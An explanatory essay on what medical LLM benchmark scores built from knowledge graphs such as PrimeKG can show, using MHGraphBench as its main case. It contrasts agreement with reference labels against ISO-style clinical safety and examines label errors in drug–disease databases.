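# What medical benchmark accuracy can and cannot show: agreement with a reference knowledge graph and clinical safety

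## Knowledge graphs, benchmark accuracy and the meaning of clinical safety

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to test how much an AI model gets right about medicine. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that take in text and produce text. Many benchmarks take their questions from exams. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from a five-year period and found that 60% of the studies tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, while 40% used hospital data. Other benchmarks start from a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts that a computer program turns into questions. Either way, the result is usually a percentage, and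 whether a high one indicates that the model is safe to use with patients depends on what the percentage counts and what "safe" means.

### Triples, labels and accuracy

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as drugs, diseases and genes. Each link has a type, the relation. A first item, a relation and a second item together make a triple, the smallest fact that the graph can hold. "Lithium, indication, bipolar disorder" is a triple. An indication is a condition that a regulator has approved a drug to treat, so this triple records that lithium is an approved treatment for bipolar disorder. Two other relations can link a drug to a disease: contraindication, for a condition in which doctors should not give the drug, and off-label use, for a use outside the drug's approval. (The word "graph" has its mathematical sense here, a set of points with lines between them,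 and has nothing to do with charts.)

This format records little medical detail. For example, the effective dose of lithium is not far below the toxic dose, and doctors check blood levels and kidney function for as long as a patient takes it, but none of this fits into three slots. The format is useful because a computer can read it and generate thousands of questions from it.

To make a question, the program hides one part of a triple. "What is the relation between lithium and bipolar disorder?" might come with four options: indication, contraindication, off-label use, or none of these. The answer that the benchmark counts as correct is the reference label, in this case "indication". The knowledge graph that supplies the labels, often a small part of a much larger one, is the reference graph. Accuracy is then the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the label. For a benchmark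 of $N$ questions, with $a_i$ for the model's answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ for the reference label,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = r_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A model that matches the label on 800 questions out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 80%.

The formula scores answers against the reference graph's labels, whether or not those labels are medically correct. If the graph contains a mistake, a model is marked right for repeating it and wrong for giving the medically correct answer. "Accuracy" on such a benchmark therefore means agreement with the reference graph, and "agreement" is often the better word. *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a mental-health benchmark built this way, describes its scores as agreement with a curated graph and not as a direct assessment of real-world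 clinical safety.

### Hazard, risk and clinical safety

The vocabulary of safety comes from engineering. *Medical devices* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, covers how to manage the risks of medical devices, including software. Engineers usually cite it as ISO 14971. ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025, so its definitions are current.

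In these definitions, harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. For example, the kidneys clear lithium from the body, so the drug can build up to toxic levels in a patient with severe kidney disease. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an assistant based on a language model, and it describes lithium as suitable for such a patient. The wrong answer is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when a doctor reads it while writing a prescription for that patient. Any resulting poisoning is the harm. The patient may well avoid being poisoned, because the doctor may know better, a pharmacist may stop the prescription, or a blood test may catch the problem in the first week. Each of these safeguards lowers the chance of harm without changing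 the model's answer.

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Estimating a risk means assigning values to both, and evaluating it means comparing the estimate with a criterion to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptability but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO explains that patients, clinicians, hospitals, governments and companies can weigh the same risk differently against the benefit they expect. Using any medical device also involves some residual risk, ISO's term for the risk that remains after every precaution.

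A claim that a model is safe is therefore incomplete until someone sets a criterion for acceptable risk, because "safe" never means "free of risk". Claiming that a model is safe because it scored 90% omits this criterion. Judging whether 90% is enough requires knowing what harm the wrong answers would do to patients, how often, and how much of that harm the people concerned would accept.

Risk also depends on who uses the device, on whom, and where, because these affect the probability of harm. ISO addresses this through intended use, the use that a manufacturer specifies for its product, which typically includes the patient population, user profile and use environment. Manufacturers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that they did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a patient might adjust a dose using a tool made for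 pharmacists.

Clinical safety can therefore be defined as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to patients when specified people use a system in a specified setting for a specified purpose. This definition covers only harm to patients, while ISO's definition of harm also includes injury to users and bystanders and damage to property.

A language model on its own may not count as a medical device. ISO's definition depends on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and the maker of a general chatbot may intend none. This distinction matters more legally than it does here, because ISO allows the same process to be used for products that are not devices. A greater problem for interpreting benchmark scores is that a model under test usually has no intended use in ISO's sense, since the test involves only a question set, without patients or users.

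The English health service applies the same idea, that safety depends partly on how software is used, through two standards. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), known as DCB0129, covers the manufacture of health IT systems and applies to the manufacturer's staff who are responsible for clinical safety when they develop or modify a product. Its companion, DCB0160, also called *Clinical Risk Management*, is for the health and care organisations that deploy and use these systems. A hospital also has to manage risk because it supplies the users, the patients and the checks. Both standards are under review, and NHS England asked manufacturers and users to send suggestions for improvement by 11 September 2026.

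Accuracy and safety, then, describe different objects. Accuracy describes a model's answers to a set of questions, and safety describes a system in use. The formulas make the gap visible. ISO leaves open how to combine probability and severity, but a common choice is to multiply them and add up the results. With $p_k$ for the probability of harm $k$ in a given setting and $s_k$ for its severity, the total is

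$$R = \sum_{k} p_k\, s_k.$$

Neither $p_k$ nor $s_k$ appears in the formula for accuracy, which gives every question the same weight $1/N$. A model therefore has the same accuracy in a pharmacy where a second person checks each answer as in a public app that people use alone, although the risk differs. A developer can also raise a model's accuracy by five points without changing the risk in a particular clinic, if the gain comes from questions that never arise there.

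Accuracy is still relevant to safety. Risk management begins with a list of hazards, and a wrong answer about a contraindication is a good candidate for that list. For this purpose, individual benchmark failures are more useful to a safety engineer than the overall score, because they are examples of what could go wrong, and even a high score does not show what else could.

### From a score to a claim

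People who design exams for humans faced a version of this problem long ago. A score describes performance on one sitting of one test, but people want to draw broader conclusions from it. Validity theory addresses when those conclusions are justified. The part most useful for medical benchmarks comes from *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990), a report published by the American College Testing Program, a maker of admissions tests.

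Kane complained that the literature gave testers plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kinds a particular test needed. Testers could therefore choose whatever was convenient and, at worst, treat one easily collected kind of evidence as sufficient.

The remedy is to start by writing down what the score is supposed to show, and then every inference and assumption needed to get from the score to that conclusion. Kane called this chain the interpretive argument. The evidence for and against its links makes up a second argument, the validity argument. On this account, one validates an interpretation of a score, not the test itself, and the same score can support one interpretation well and another badly. Kane's later paper, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, kept the scheme but renamed the chain the interpretation/use argument.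 The new name makes clear that a decision based on a score needs justification as much as a description does.

Passing a medical licensing exam is a reasonable proxy for a person's readiness to start practising, because examiners have refined these exams over decades by observing human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same is true of a language model. The questions and marking scheme are the same, but the observations connecting scores with competence all concerned people.

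Some theorists reject Kane's usage and hold that validity belongs to the test itself, which is valid if it measures what its makers intend. This is close to what many researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The "construct" is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as depression in a person or, by analogy, medical reasoning in a model. The choice between the two views makes little difference to a claim about safety. Clinical safety is not a trait of a model, so it cannot be the construct of any test of the model alone, and even a perfectly valid test of medical knowledge would not be enough to establish it.

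Using Kane's approach, we can divide the argument from a score on a graph-based benchmark to a claim of clinical safety into five steps, each an assumption that might be false.

1. **The labels are right.** The reference graph lists lithium as indicated for bipolar disorder, and medicine agrees. Where a label is wrong or out of date, agreement with it is no merit.
2. **Right answers reflect knowledge.** The model chose "indication" because it has the fact. It did not guess luckily among four options or pick up a clue in the wording.
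3. **The score registers the errors that matter.** If the model were prone to dangerous mistakes, the percentage would show it. A plain average counts a missed contraindication exactly as it counts a confusion between an approved use and an off-label one.
4. **Knowledge carries over to decisions about patients.** A model that can pick "contraindication" for lithium and severe kidney disease from a list also raises the problem unprompted, when a doctor describes a 70-year-old with bipolar disorder and failing kidneys and asks what to prescribe.
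5. **Good decisions carry over to safe use.** Doctors or patients read the advice, understand it and act on it sensibly, and the checks around them catch enough of the remaining errors to keep the risk acceptable.

The claim at the end needs all five, so it is only as strong as the weakest of them. In terms of probability, the chance that every step holds can't exceed the chance that the least certain one does:

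$$P(S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge \dots \wedge S_5) \le \min_i P(S_i).$$

The probability that the whole argument holds will usually be lower than that of its weakest step. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance of holding, all five will hold only about 59% of the time. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures only illustrate how quickly modest doubts add up. If four steps were certain and the fifth had a one in five chance, the whole argument would also have a one in five chance, however good the benchmark.

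For this reason, Kane advised gathering evidence first on the most doubtful parts of an argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework for medical educators, repeats this advice and adds that the most important inferences concern a score's implications and the decisions based on it. These are the last of the five steps and the furthest from what a benchmark measures. Ten thousand more questions from the same graph would make the percentage more precise, but they would not show how a tired doctor reads the model's advice.

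If a step fails, the score is no longer a reason to call the model safe, but the failure does not show that the model is dangerous. Calling it safe would then require other evidence, such as a trial of the whole system in a clinic.

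## How a knowledge graph is turned into test questions

In a graph-based benchmark, a short program generates the questions, and its design choices determine what a high score means. MHGraphBench is a useful example because Liu and colleagues describe nearly every step of how it was built, including the random seed.

### Cutting a mental-health graph out of PrimeKG

Liu and colleagues built the questions from PrimeKG, a large public knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, genes and other biomedical items. Most of it is unrelated to psychiatry, so they picked out 44 psychiatric diseases by hand. They then dropped a genetic syndrome outside the intended scope and "multiple personality disorder", which they considered an outdated term. They kept "neurotic depression", although that term is also dated. The remaining 42 are the seed diseases, which range from schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to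 specific phobia and binge eating disorder.

The program collects every link in PrimeKG that involves a seed disease and keeps those of seven relation types, which gives 9,242 links. It then writes each link in a standard direction, for example with the drug first and the disease second, and deletes duplicates. That leaves 4,621 triples, exactly half, probably because PrimeKG stores each link once in each direction. If so, deleting the duplicates loses no information.

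| Relation | Triples | Share of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Disease–protein (a gene or protein associated with the disease) | 3,565 | 77% |
| Contraindication | 556 | 12% |
| Indication | 234 | 5% |
| Disease–disease | 84 | 2% |
| Disease–phenotype (a symptom or other observable trait) | 82 | 2% |
| Off-label use | 54 | 1% |
| Exposure–disease (for example, a chemical linked to the disease) | 46 | 1% |

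These triples connect 1,847 items, called entities, of which 1,326 are genes or proteins, 345 are drugs and 75 are diseases. Only 844 triples, under a fifth of the total, concern which drugs to give or avoid. The mental-health graph is therefore mostly a list of genes and proteins associated with psychiatric disorders, which few prescribers would need to recall.

### Nine families of question

From this graph the program generates 14,288 multiple-choice questions in nine families. The model has to answer each with a single letter.

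| Family | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | Choose the type of an entity, such as drug or disease, from five options | 1,847 |
| Entity clustering | Find the odd one out among five entities | 2,000 |
| Fact checking | Judge whether a triple is true | 4,000 |
| Relation typing | Choose the types of entity that a relation connects | 7 |
| Relation prediction | Choose the relation between a drug and a disease | 1,634 |
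| Two-hop verification | Judge whether a drug has a relation to a disease, given two related facts | 1,200 |
| Two-hop selection | Choose that relation from four options | 1,200 |
| Two-hop verification with evidence | The same as verification, with short reference texts | 1,200 |
| Two-hop selection with evidence | The same as selection, with short reference texts | 1,200 |

Relation typing has only seven questions because there are only seven relations.

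To create false statements for half of the fact-checking questions, the program takes a real triple and swaps one of its entities for another of the same type. For example, "lithium, indication, bipolar disorder" might become "lithium, indication, agoraphobia". Matching the type prevents a model from spotting the false version merely because it has a gene where a disease should be. The program keeps the altered triple only if it does not appear in the mental-health graph.

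Each relation has equal numbers of true and false triples, but some relations supply more of the 4,000 fact-checking questions than others. Liu and colleagues count 2,983 questions involving disease–protein links. One is a relation-typing question and the rest can only be fact-checking questions, so about three quarters of the fact-checking score comes from questions about genes and proteins.

Relation prediction is much closer to prescribing. The following item is an illustration, not a question from the benchmark:

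> What is the relation between the drug bupropion and the disease bulimia nervosa?
>
> (A) indication  (B) contraindication  (C) off-label use  (D) none

The correct choice is B. Bupropion is an antidepressant that can cause seizures, and people with bulimia are at higher risk of having them.

For questions with the label "none", the program samples a drug and a disease that have no link in the graph. The label means only that the graph doesn't contain a link, so one may still be known in medicine. Liu and colleagues don't report how many questions have this label, but the graph has only 844 drug–disease triples. If the program used each triple at most once, at least 790 of the 1,634 questions must have the label "none".

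### Two-hop questions and added evidence

A two-hop question gives the model a chain of two triples. The first connects a drug to a disease, and the second connects that disease to another disease. The model then has to judge the drug against the second disease. Another illustration:

> Bupropion has a contraindication for bulimia nervosa. Bulimia nervosa is related to anorexia nervosa. Does bupropion have a drug–disease relation to anorexia nervosa?
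>
> (A) yes  (B) no

The label is A if the graph also contains a direct link between bupropion and anorexia nervosa, and B if it doesn't. The program is designed to produce an even split between A and B labels. In the selection version, the model chooses which relation holds.

Liu and colleagues describe this as short-chain reasoning, but the chain doesn't determine the answer. Fluoxetine, another antidepressant, has US approval for bulimia but not for anorexia, so what holds for one of two related diseases need not hold for the other. A model must either recall the third fact or guess it from the similarity between the two diseases. The score can't distinguish recall from guessing, and neither is quite what "reasoning" suggests.

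In the evidence versions, the program adds text from PrimeKG's own tables, such as the definition of a disease or a drug's mechanism of action, cut to 220 characters per field. To avoid giving away the answer, it replaces words like "indication" and "off-label" with a neutral placeholder. However, it keeps the text of the drug table's "indication" field under a new heading, "Clinical use". That text can still describe what the drug treats using different words, so some of these questions can be answered largely by reading the supplied text.

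### Results for the 15 models

Liu and colleagues tested five GPT models from OpenAI and ten open-source models, four of them adapted for medicine. The GPT models scored highest, followed by Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose open model. The table gives their accuracy in percent on seven of the nine families, along with the score expected from random guessing.

| Model | Entity typing | Fact checking | Relation prediction | Two-hop verification | … with evidence | Two-hop selection | … with evidence |
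|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.62 | 63.32 | 54.96 | 57.58 | 71.42 | 64.00 | 61.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.05 | 63.35 | 58.63 | 50.17 | 61.08 | 65.58 | 67.58 |
| GPT-4o | 97.40 | 63.45 | 53.55 | 62.08 | 68.83 | 54.25 | 61.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.48 | 64.35 | 57.28 | 50.25 | 59.67 | 59.83 | 65.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.27 | 62.50 | 58.08 | 50.17 | 60.00 | 60.83 | 64.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.45 | 58.40 | 38.43 | 50.50 | 61.25 | 59.00 | 50.08 |
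| Random guessing | 20 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

On entity typing, the leading models identify what type of thing an entity is with 97 to 98% accuracy. This is easy because a name like "schizoaffective disorder" indicates the type. The best score on relation prediction is 58.63%, which means that even the best model disagrees with the reference label on about four out of ten drug–disease pairs. Liu and colleagues call the difference between the two tasks a recognition-to-judgment gap. The gap is large, but its exact size doesn't measure how much harder judgment is, because the two question families differ in their number of options and in how they produce wrong answers.

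The models did worse on two-hop verification. Three of the five GPT models scored no better than chance, and the highest score was 62.08%, from GPT-4o. The highest score on two-hop selection was 65.58%.

Adding evidence to the prompt raised all five GPT models' verification scores by between 7 and 14 points. On selection, four of the five improved, but GPT-4.1 lost 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-32B gained nearly 11 points on verification but lost almost 9 on selection. So adding information to the prompt does not always improve answers, even when it comes from the same source as the answer key.

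All four medical models had lower overall averages than Qwen2.5-32B. Some open models scored below random guessing even on entity typing, which suggests they had trouble with the single-letter format as well as the medicine. All 15 models predate the strongest models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the best current models would score.

### Coverage, and why it changes the ranking

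An average over families gives no idea of which parts of the graph a model handles well. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second set of measures, which they call coverage. They start with entity correctness. For an entity $e$, this is

$$c(e) = \frac{k(e)}{n(e)},$$

where $n(e)$ counts the questions that involve $e$ and $k(e)$ counts those that the model gets right. It is ordinary accuracy, restricted to the questions about one entity. Relation correctness, $c(r)$, is the same for a relation $r$. The score of a triple with first item $h$, relation $r$ and second item $t$ is the mean of three parts:

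$$s = \frac{c(h) + c(r) + c(t)}{3}.$$

Triple coverage is the average of these scores over all 4,621 triples:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{4621}}{4621}.$$

Coverage of 65% does not mean that a model knows 65% of the graph, because a triple's score does not show whether the model knows that triple. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions about lithium, 80% of those about indications and 60% of those about bipolar disorder. The triple "lithium, indication, bipolar disorder" then scores 77%, the average of the three, even if the model got the one question about that triple wrong.

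Coverage is really a different way of weighting the same answers. An entity that belongs to many triples enters the sum many times, so the formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{2D_E + D_R}{3},$$

where $D_E$ is the average entity correctness, with each entity weighted by its number of triples, and $D_R$ is the same for relations. The published figures fit: GPT-5-mini has $D_E = 66.26\%$ and $D_R = 63.30\%$, which gives its reported coverage of 65.27%. Disease–protein links make up 77% of the weight in $D_R$. In $D_E$, at least half of the weight falls on the 42 seed diseases, since every triple contains at least one of them.

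The accuracy average is weighted quite differently from coverage. With relation typing left out, as Liu and colleagues recommend because it has only seven questions, the average counts eight families equally, four of them two-hop. GPT-4.1 comes first with 70.28%, against 68.38% for GPT-5-mini, but its lead comes entirely from the two-hop families. GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead on the other four taken together. It also does better on disease–protein links, at 65.9% against 62.9%, and these links carry most of the weight that coverage gives to relations. GPT-5-mini therefore leads on coverage, with GPT-4.1 third at 63.57%. Neither ranking is the correct one, and a hospital choosing between the two models would want weights that reflect its own patients, which neither average has.

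GPT-5.2 falls further, from second place on accuracy to fifth on coverage, with 54.97%. Liu and colleagues infer that its correct answers are spread less evenly across the graph, but the drop probably comes from an error in the data. They report that GPT-5.2 answered 46.0% of the disease–protein questions correctly and scored 63.35% on fact checking. Those same questions make up about three quarters of fact checking, so even a perfect score on the rest would bring it to only about 60%. The two results therefore can't describe the same set of answers. For the other four GPT models, the corresponding figures are within two points of each other, so the problem seems to be confined to GPT-5.2. Its coverage is best ignored until someone recalculates it.

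### Why researchers build tests this way

Once someone has written the templates, a program can produce thousands of questions with almost no further work, and anyone with the same files and random seed can reproduce them. Writing questions from the literature takes far more labour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 13,250 questions from research papers for *LG-Bench*, a life-sciences benchmark from October 2026. A committee of three models rejected about a fifth of them. Experts from a team of four with doctorates in the life sciences then checked 4,153 questions and rejected another 397.

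Labels from a graph are also easy to trace. When a model disagrees with the answer key, a researcher can look up the triple behind the question instead of debating what an examiner meant. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, obtained each of their 150 answers with a database query and then had experts check the results. The query shows where an answer came from, but not whether the underlying fact is right.

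The third advantage is control over the wrong options. A human author tends to write some silly distractors and others that are arguably correct. A program can apply one rule to every question, such as replacing a disease only with another disease, and can then sort the errors by drug, disease or relation. Sorting by relation let Liu and colleagues find that contraindications were the hardest relation in their graph.

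Automatically generated questions can be used in a test without anyone reading them. Liu and colleagues had no experts check a sample, which they acknowledge as a limitation. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) contains a checklist that suggests what a reviewer would look for. The triple must be a defensible medical claim and precise enough to interpret. Answering the question must require that triple, and no other option may be equally defensible. A program can follow its own rules and still produce a question that fails this last requirement. For example, a drug may be indicated for adults with a disease but contraindicated for pregnant women with the same disease. If the question mentions no patient, "indication" and "contraindication" are both reasonable answers.

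### Other tests derived from graphs

Other researchers have kept the basic method and changed the parts that look weakest in MHGraphBench, including the selection of facts. Taking every triple around a disease fills a test with gene associations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, instead extracted the medical terms from questions in existing benchmarks and looked up only those terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies with 78 million relations. Their 3,000 items are short statements that a model marks true or false. For each true statement they made three false ones by swapping in another entity of the same type, so a model that always answers "false" would score 75%. The Llama 3 models averaged less than that, at 68%. The GPT models averaged 83%, but only 69% on the true statements.

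A model that must choose a letter also cannot answer "I do not know." *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) describes EBMQA, a set of 105,222 questions that always include that option. The questions come from a knowledge graph built from more than 50,000 research papers by Kahun, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. Most ask for a number, typically the share of people with a disease who show a given sign, and the model picks a range.

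Accuracy in EBMQA leaves out the questions a model declines, which makes models harder to compare. On numerical questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 61.3% and GPT-4 56.7%, but Claude declined more than a third of them and GPT-4 hardly any. On the questions that both answered, Claude's lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.7. Unlike MHGraphBench, EBMQA also includes a human comparison. Two doctors and four medical students in their clinical years answered 100 of the numerical questions and scored 82.3%, against 64.3% for Claude and 55.8% for GPT-4. A human score helps to show whether a model scores low because it lacks knowledge or because the questions are bad.

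Several groups have built tests on PrimeKG. PrimeKGQA, one of the datasets used in *Beyond Reachability* (2026), has 83,999 questions with matching database queries. *BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) gives no answer options. A typical two-hop question asks the model to name a disease treated by a drug that has a certain side effect. Unlike in MHGraphBench, the chain defines the answer, and the model has to identify the intermediate drug itself. Many answers can be right, so a program accepts any reply close enough in meaning to one on the list. The best model, o3-mini, scored 37.93% on one-hop questions and 14.57% on two-hop ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also scored exactly 14.57% on the two-hop questions. Identical scores over 7,633 questions look like a fault in the scoring, though Kim and colleagues suggest that the three models may share some reasoning ability.

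A graph can also store more than isolated facts. Psychiatrists built the graph behind *MentalBench* (2026) by encoding the criteria for 23 disorders from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, along with rules for telling the disorders apart. Its questions are diagnostic scenarios, which other psychiatric benchmarks based on single triples cannot produce. The graph in LG-Bench connects questions on similar subjects, and Sun and colleagues use it to see whether a model's correct answers cluster together or are scattered among mistakes. The answer labels come from the papers, not the graph, so GPT-5's 91% score on the 10,200 questions does not measure agreement with a knowledge graph.

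The most elaborate design labels each claim in the graph with an identifier, its evidence and the patients it applies to. In *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed tried this in August 2026 with 257 claims about heart disease. GPT-5.4 was given 80 scenarios, each in four versions: one without help from the graph and three with different extracts from it. A program could then check which treatment the model chose, which claims it relied on, which side effects it mentioned and whether its sources supported its answer.

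On choice of treatment alone, the model scored 94.8% without the graph, its best result, and 88.6% with the fullest extract. The lower score comes from nine wrong answers in 79 scored scenarios, and the published figures imply that all nine scenarios were designed to have too little evidence for a confident recommendation. The model identified the lack of evidence every time, but the program still marked its choice of treatment wrong.

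## How far the reference graph can be trusted as an answer key

Treating a score on MHGraphBench as evidence of safety first requires assuming that the labels, which come from PrimeKG, are medically correct. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many are wrong. The history of the labels and physicians' checks of similar databases show what kinds of errors tend to occur and give a rough idea of how often.

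### Where a PrimeKG label comes from

Chandak, Huang and Zitnik assembled PrimeKG from 20 sources (*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, 2023). The links between drugs and diseases come from DrugCentral, an online drug database, which they downloaded on 1 June 2021. For drugs approved before 2012, which include lithium and most other psychiatric drugs, DrugCentral's curators took the indications from an existing set of medical vocabularies. For newer drugs, they extracted the indications from drug labels, the official documents that describe what each product is for.

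Chandak and colleagues then had to make the disease names match, so they translated terms from other vocabularies into the Mondo Disease Ontology, a standard hierarchical list of diseases. Where no direct cross-reference existed, they translated through a third vocabulary.

Mondo was too fine-grained. It has 37 entries for autism, including "Autism, susceptibility to, 1", which is not something a doctor would diagnose. Chandak and colleagues therefore merged diseases with nearly identical names. A program first grouped names that differed only in a short ending, such as a number. A language model trained on clinical text then compared the names of the resulting groups, and the researchers approved the closest matches by hand. This reduced 22,236 disease terms (22,205 elsewhere in the paper) to 17,080 diseases. The researchers would have preferred to rely on specialists in each disease, but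 found that too slow and expensive.

A merged disease inherits the drug links of all its parts, so if two subtypes need different drugs, the answer key no longer shows which subtype each drug is for. Every Cure's *v0.12.0* (2025), a release of a combined graph for finding new uses for existing drugs, includes a version of PrimeKG in which the developers separated the merged diseases again.

The paper is also inconsistent about its indication and contraindication labels, which appear in opposite proportions in its text and its table of links. The table counts every link in both directions, so the figures below are half of those printed.

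| Relation | DrugCentral links, from the text | PrimeKG links, from the table | MHGraphBench triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 26,698 | 9,388 | 234 |
| Contraindication | 8,642 | 30,675 | 556 |
| Off-label use | 1,917 | 2,568 | 54 |

The most likely explanation is that the text swaps the first two names. A swap in the data would be far worse because it would reverse the meaning of most drug questions in MHGraphBench, but the models' answers suggest that this did not happen. GPT-4o agreed with the label on 81.9% of the questions involving indications, which would be very hard to explain if those labels marked contraindications.

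A link in the finished graph doesn't include a date, a patient group or a reference to its source document. A researcher who doubts a label can trace it to DrugCentral, but has to look for the evidence there.

PrimeKG's data may also be out of date. Chandak and colleagues published instructions for building a fresh version, but the project's web page (Zitnik Lab, *Precision Medicine Oriented Knowledge Graph*) still links to the 2023 paper and a set of deposited files. The same Harvard lab released a newer graph, *OptimusKG*, in April 2026. Liu and colleagues used PrimeKG's data files and mention no rebuild, so their drug labels most likely date from 2021.

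Irregular updating is common in this field. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 biomedical graphs, including PrimeKG, against five criteria for updates and versions, such as clearly identified stable versions, a public place to request corrections and more than one update a year. The review counted partial compliance as a pass, but only three graphs met all five criteria, and PrimeKG was not one of them.

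### Wrong links

DrugCentral has had some plainly wrong entries. It listed digitalis poisoning as an indication for digoxin, a heart drug that causes digitalis poisoning in overdose. A program that searches text for disease names can easily make this kind of mistake, because drug labels also name the diseases that a drug causes or makes worse.

To find out how common such problems were, a team of 15 researchers and graduate students read the US labels for 158 cancer and heart drugs by hand and recorded each indication. About 40% of the indications that DrugCentral gave for these drugs were missing from their list, even after two physicians had matched up synonyms.

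The true error rate is probably well below 40%. The team read only one label per drug, while DrugCentral appears to combine the labels of all products that contain the drug. Tretinoin, for example, treats acne in some products and leukaemia in others, so someone who read only one label would miss a genuine use. The comparison also left out psychiatric drugs and the roughly 22% of DrugCentral's indications that had no usable disease code. The team finished reading the labels in 2017, so DrugCentral's curators had four years to correct mistakes before Chandak and colleagues downloaded the data.

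PharmacotherapyDB gives a more direct estimate, because physicians judged every entry. *Announcing PharmacotherapyDB*, a 2016 post on the open research platform Thinklab, reports that the project collected 1,388 drug–disease pairs from four existing sources of indications. The physicians judged that 243 of the pairs (17.5%) were not indications. DrugCentral was not one of the four sources, but they were similar to it and included drug labels, medical websites and health records.

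| Sources that listed the pair | Pairs | Rejected by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | 914 | 23.0% |
| Two | 287 | 8.0% |
| Three | 123 | 8.1% |
| Four | 64 | 0% |

Agreement between sources was a good sign that a drug–disease pair was right. PrimeKG takes its drug–disease links from one database, so it lacks this check.

The figure of 243 depends on what counts as an indication. The project's discussion page, Thinklab's *Expert curation of our indication catalog for disease-modifying treatments*, reports that the first two physicians agreed on only 68% of the pairs and that both rejected the same 146. A third physician then reviewed all the pairs under extra rules, including one that kept drugs doctors had stopped using because of side effects. The project also accepted off-label uses with reasonable evidence. MHGraphBench treats indication and off-label use as different answers, so some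 pairs that the physicians accepted would have the wrong label there.

One source listed tooth decay as an indication for cocaine, a type of entry that was rejected. The error probably arose because a cocaine solution is approved as a local anaesthetic for the mouth. A physician on the project pointed out that cocaine also speeds up tooth decay.

In *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, the project's researchers (Himmelstein et al.) trained and tested their prediction method on the 755 pairs in which the physicians had judged that the drug changes the course of the disease, rather than using the raw list as an answer key. These were just over half of the pairs they had started with.

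### Conditions that a triple leaves out

Other labels are neither right nor wrong, because the fact is true only under certain conditions. The antipsychotic olanzapine has US approval for treatment-resistant depression, but only in combination with fluoxetine. Including the triple "olanzapine, indication, major depressive disorder" would mislead a doctor about most patients with depression, but leaving it out would omit an approved option for the few who have already tried other drugs without success.

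Such conditions are common enough that the team reading labels for cancer and heart drugs recorded five kinds: another drug, another therapy, another illness, a genetic variant, and timing, such as the patient's age or the stage of treatment. For example, rituximab treats two rare blood vessel diseases in adults when doctors combine it with steroids. Clofarabine, a leukaemia drug, is for patients aged 1 to 21.

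Dropping the qualifying condition from an indication can even change what the drug appears to do. Alprostadil keeps a blood vessel near the heart open in newborns with certain heart defects until surgeons can operate. DrugCentral listed some of the defects themselves as indications, as if the drug treated them.

To solve this problem, the benchmark's designer would have to store the conditions separately, as Mumtaz and colleagues did for heart disease, and include them in the questions. Curating the same triples more carefully wouldn't solve it.

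### Missing links that count as false

A train timetable is normally complete, so if it lists no train at 9:15, there isn't one. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from the database is false. Medical databases require the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown, because nobody has recorded every true fact about every drug.

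Liu and colleagues warn that a missing link is not evidence that a claim is false, but their program still treats missing links that way (the closed-world assumption) to produce its false statements and "none" labels.

The overlapping diseases in MHGraphBench show why this is risky. The 42 seed diseases include schizophrenia, early-onset schizophrenia, paranoid schizophrenia and treatment-refractory schizophrenia. Risperidone is approved for schizophrenia, and a doctor would expect that approval to cover paranoid schizophrenia, which is a type of schizophrenia. But if the graph links risperidone only to the general term, the program can use "risperidone, indication, paranoid schizophrenia" as a false statement, and a model that calls it true loses a mark.

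DrugCentral has had a gap of this kind. It listed psychotic disorder but not schizophrenia as an indication for reserpine, an old blood-pressure drug. The team that read the labels by hand found both indications.

If a drug is linked to a disease, copying that link to all of the disease's subtypes would fill some gaps but create new errors, so a person has to decide which links to copy. For example, treatment-refractory schizophrenia has not responded to standard drugs, so an approval for schizophrenia in general is a poor reason to recommend one of those drugs again.

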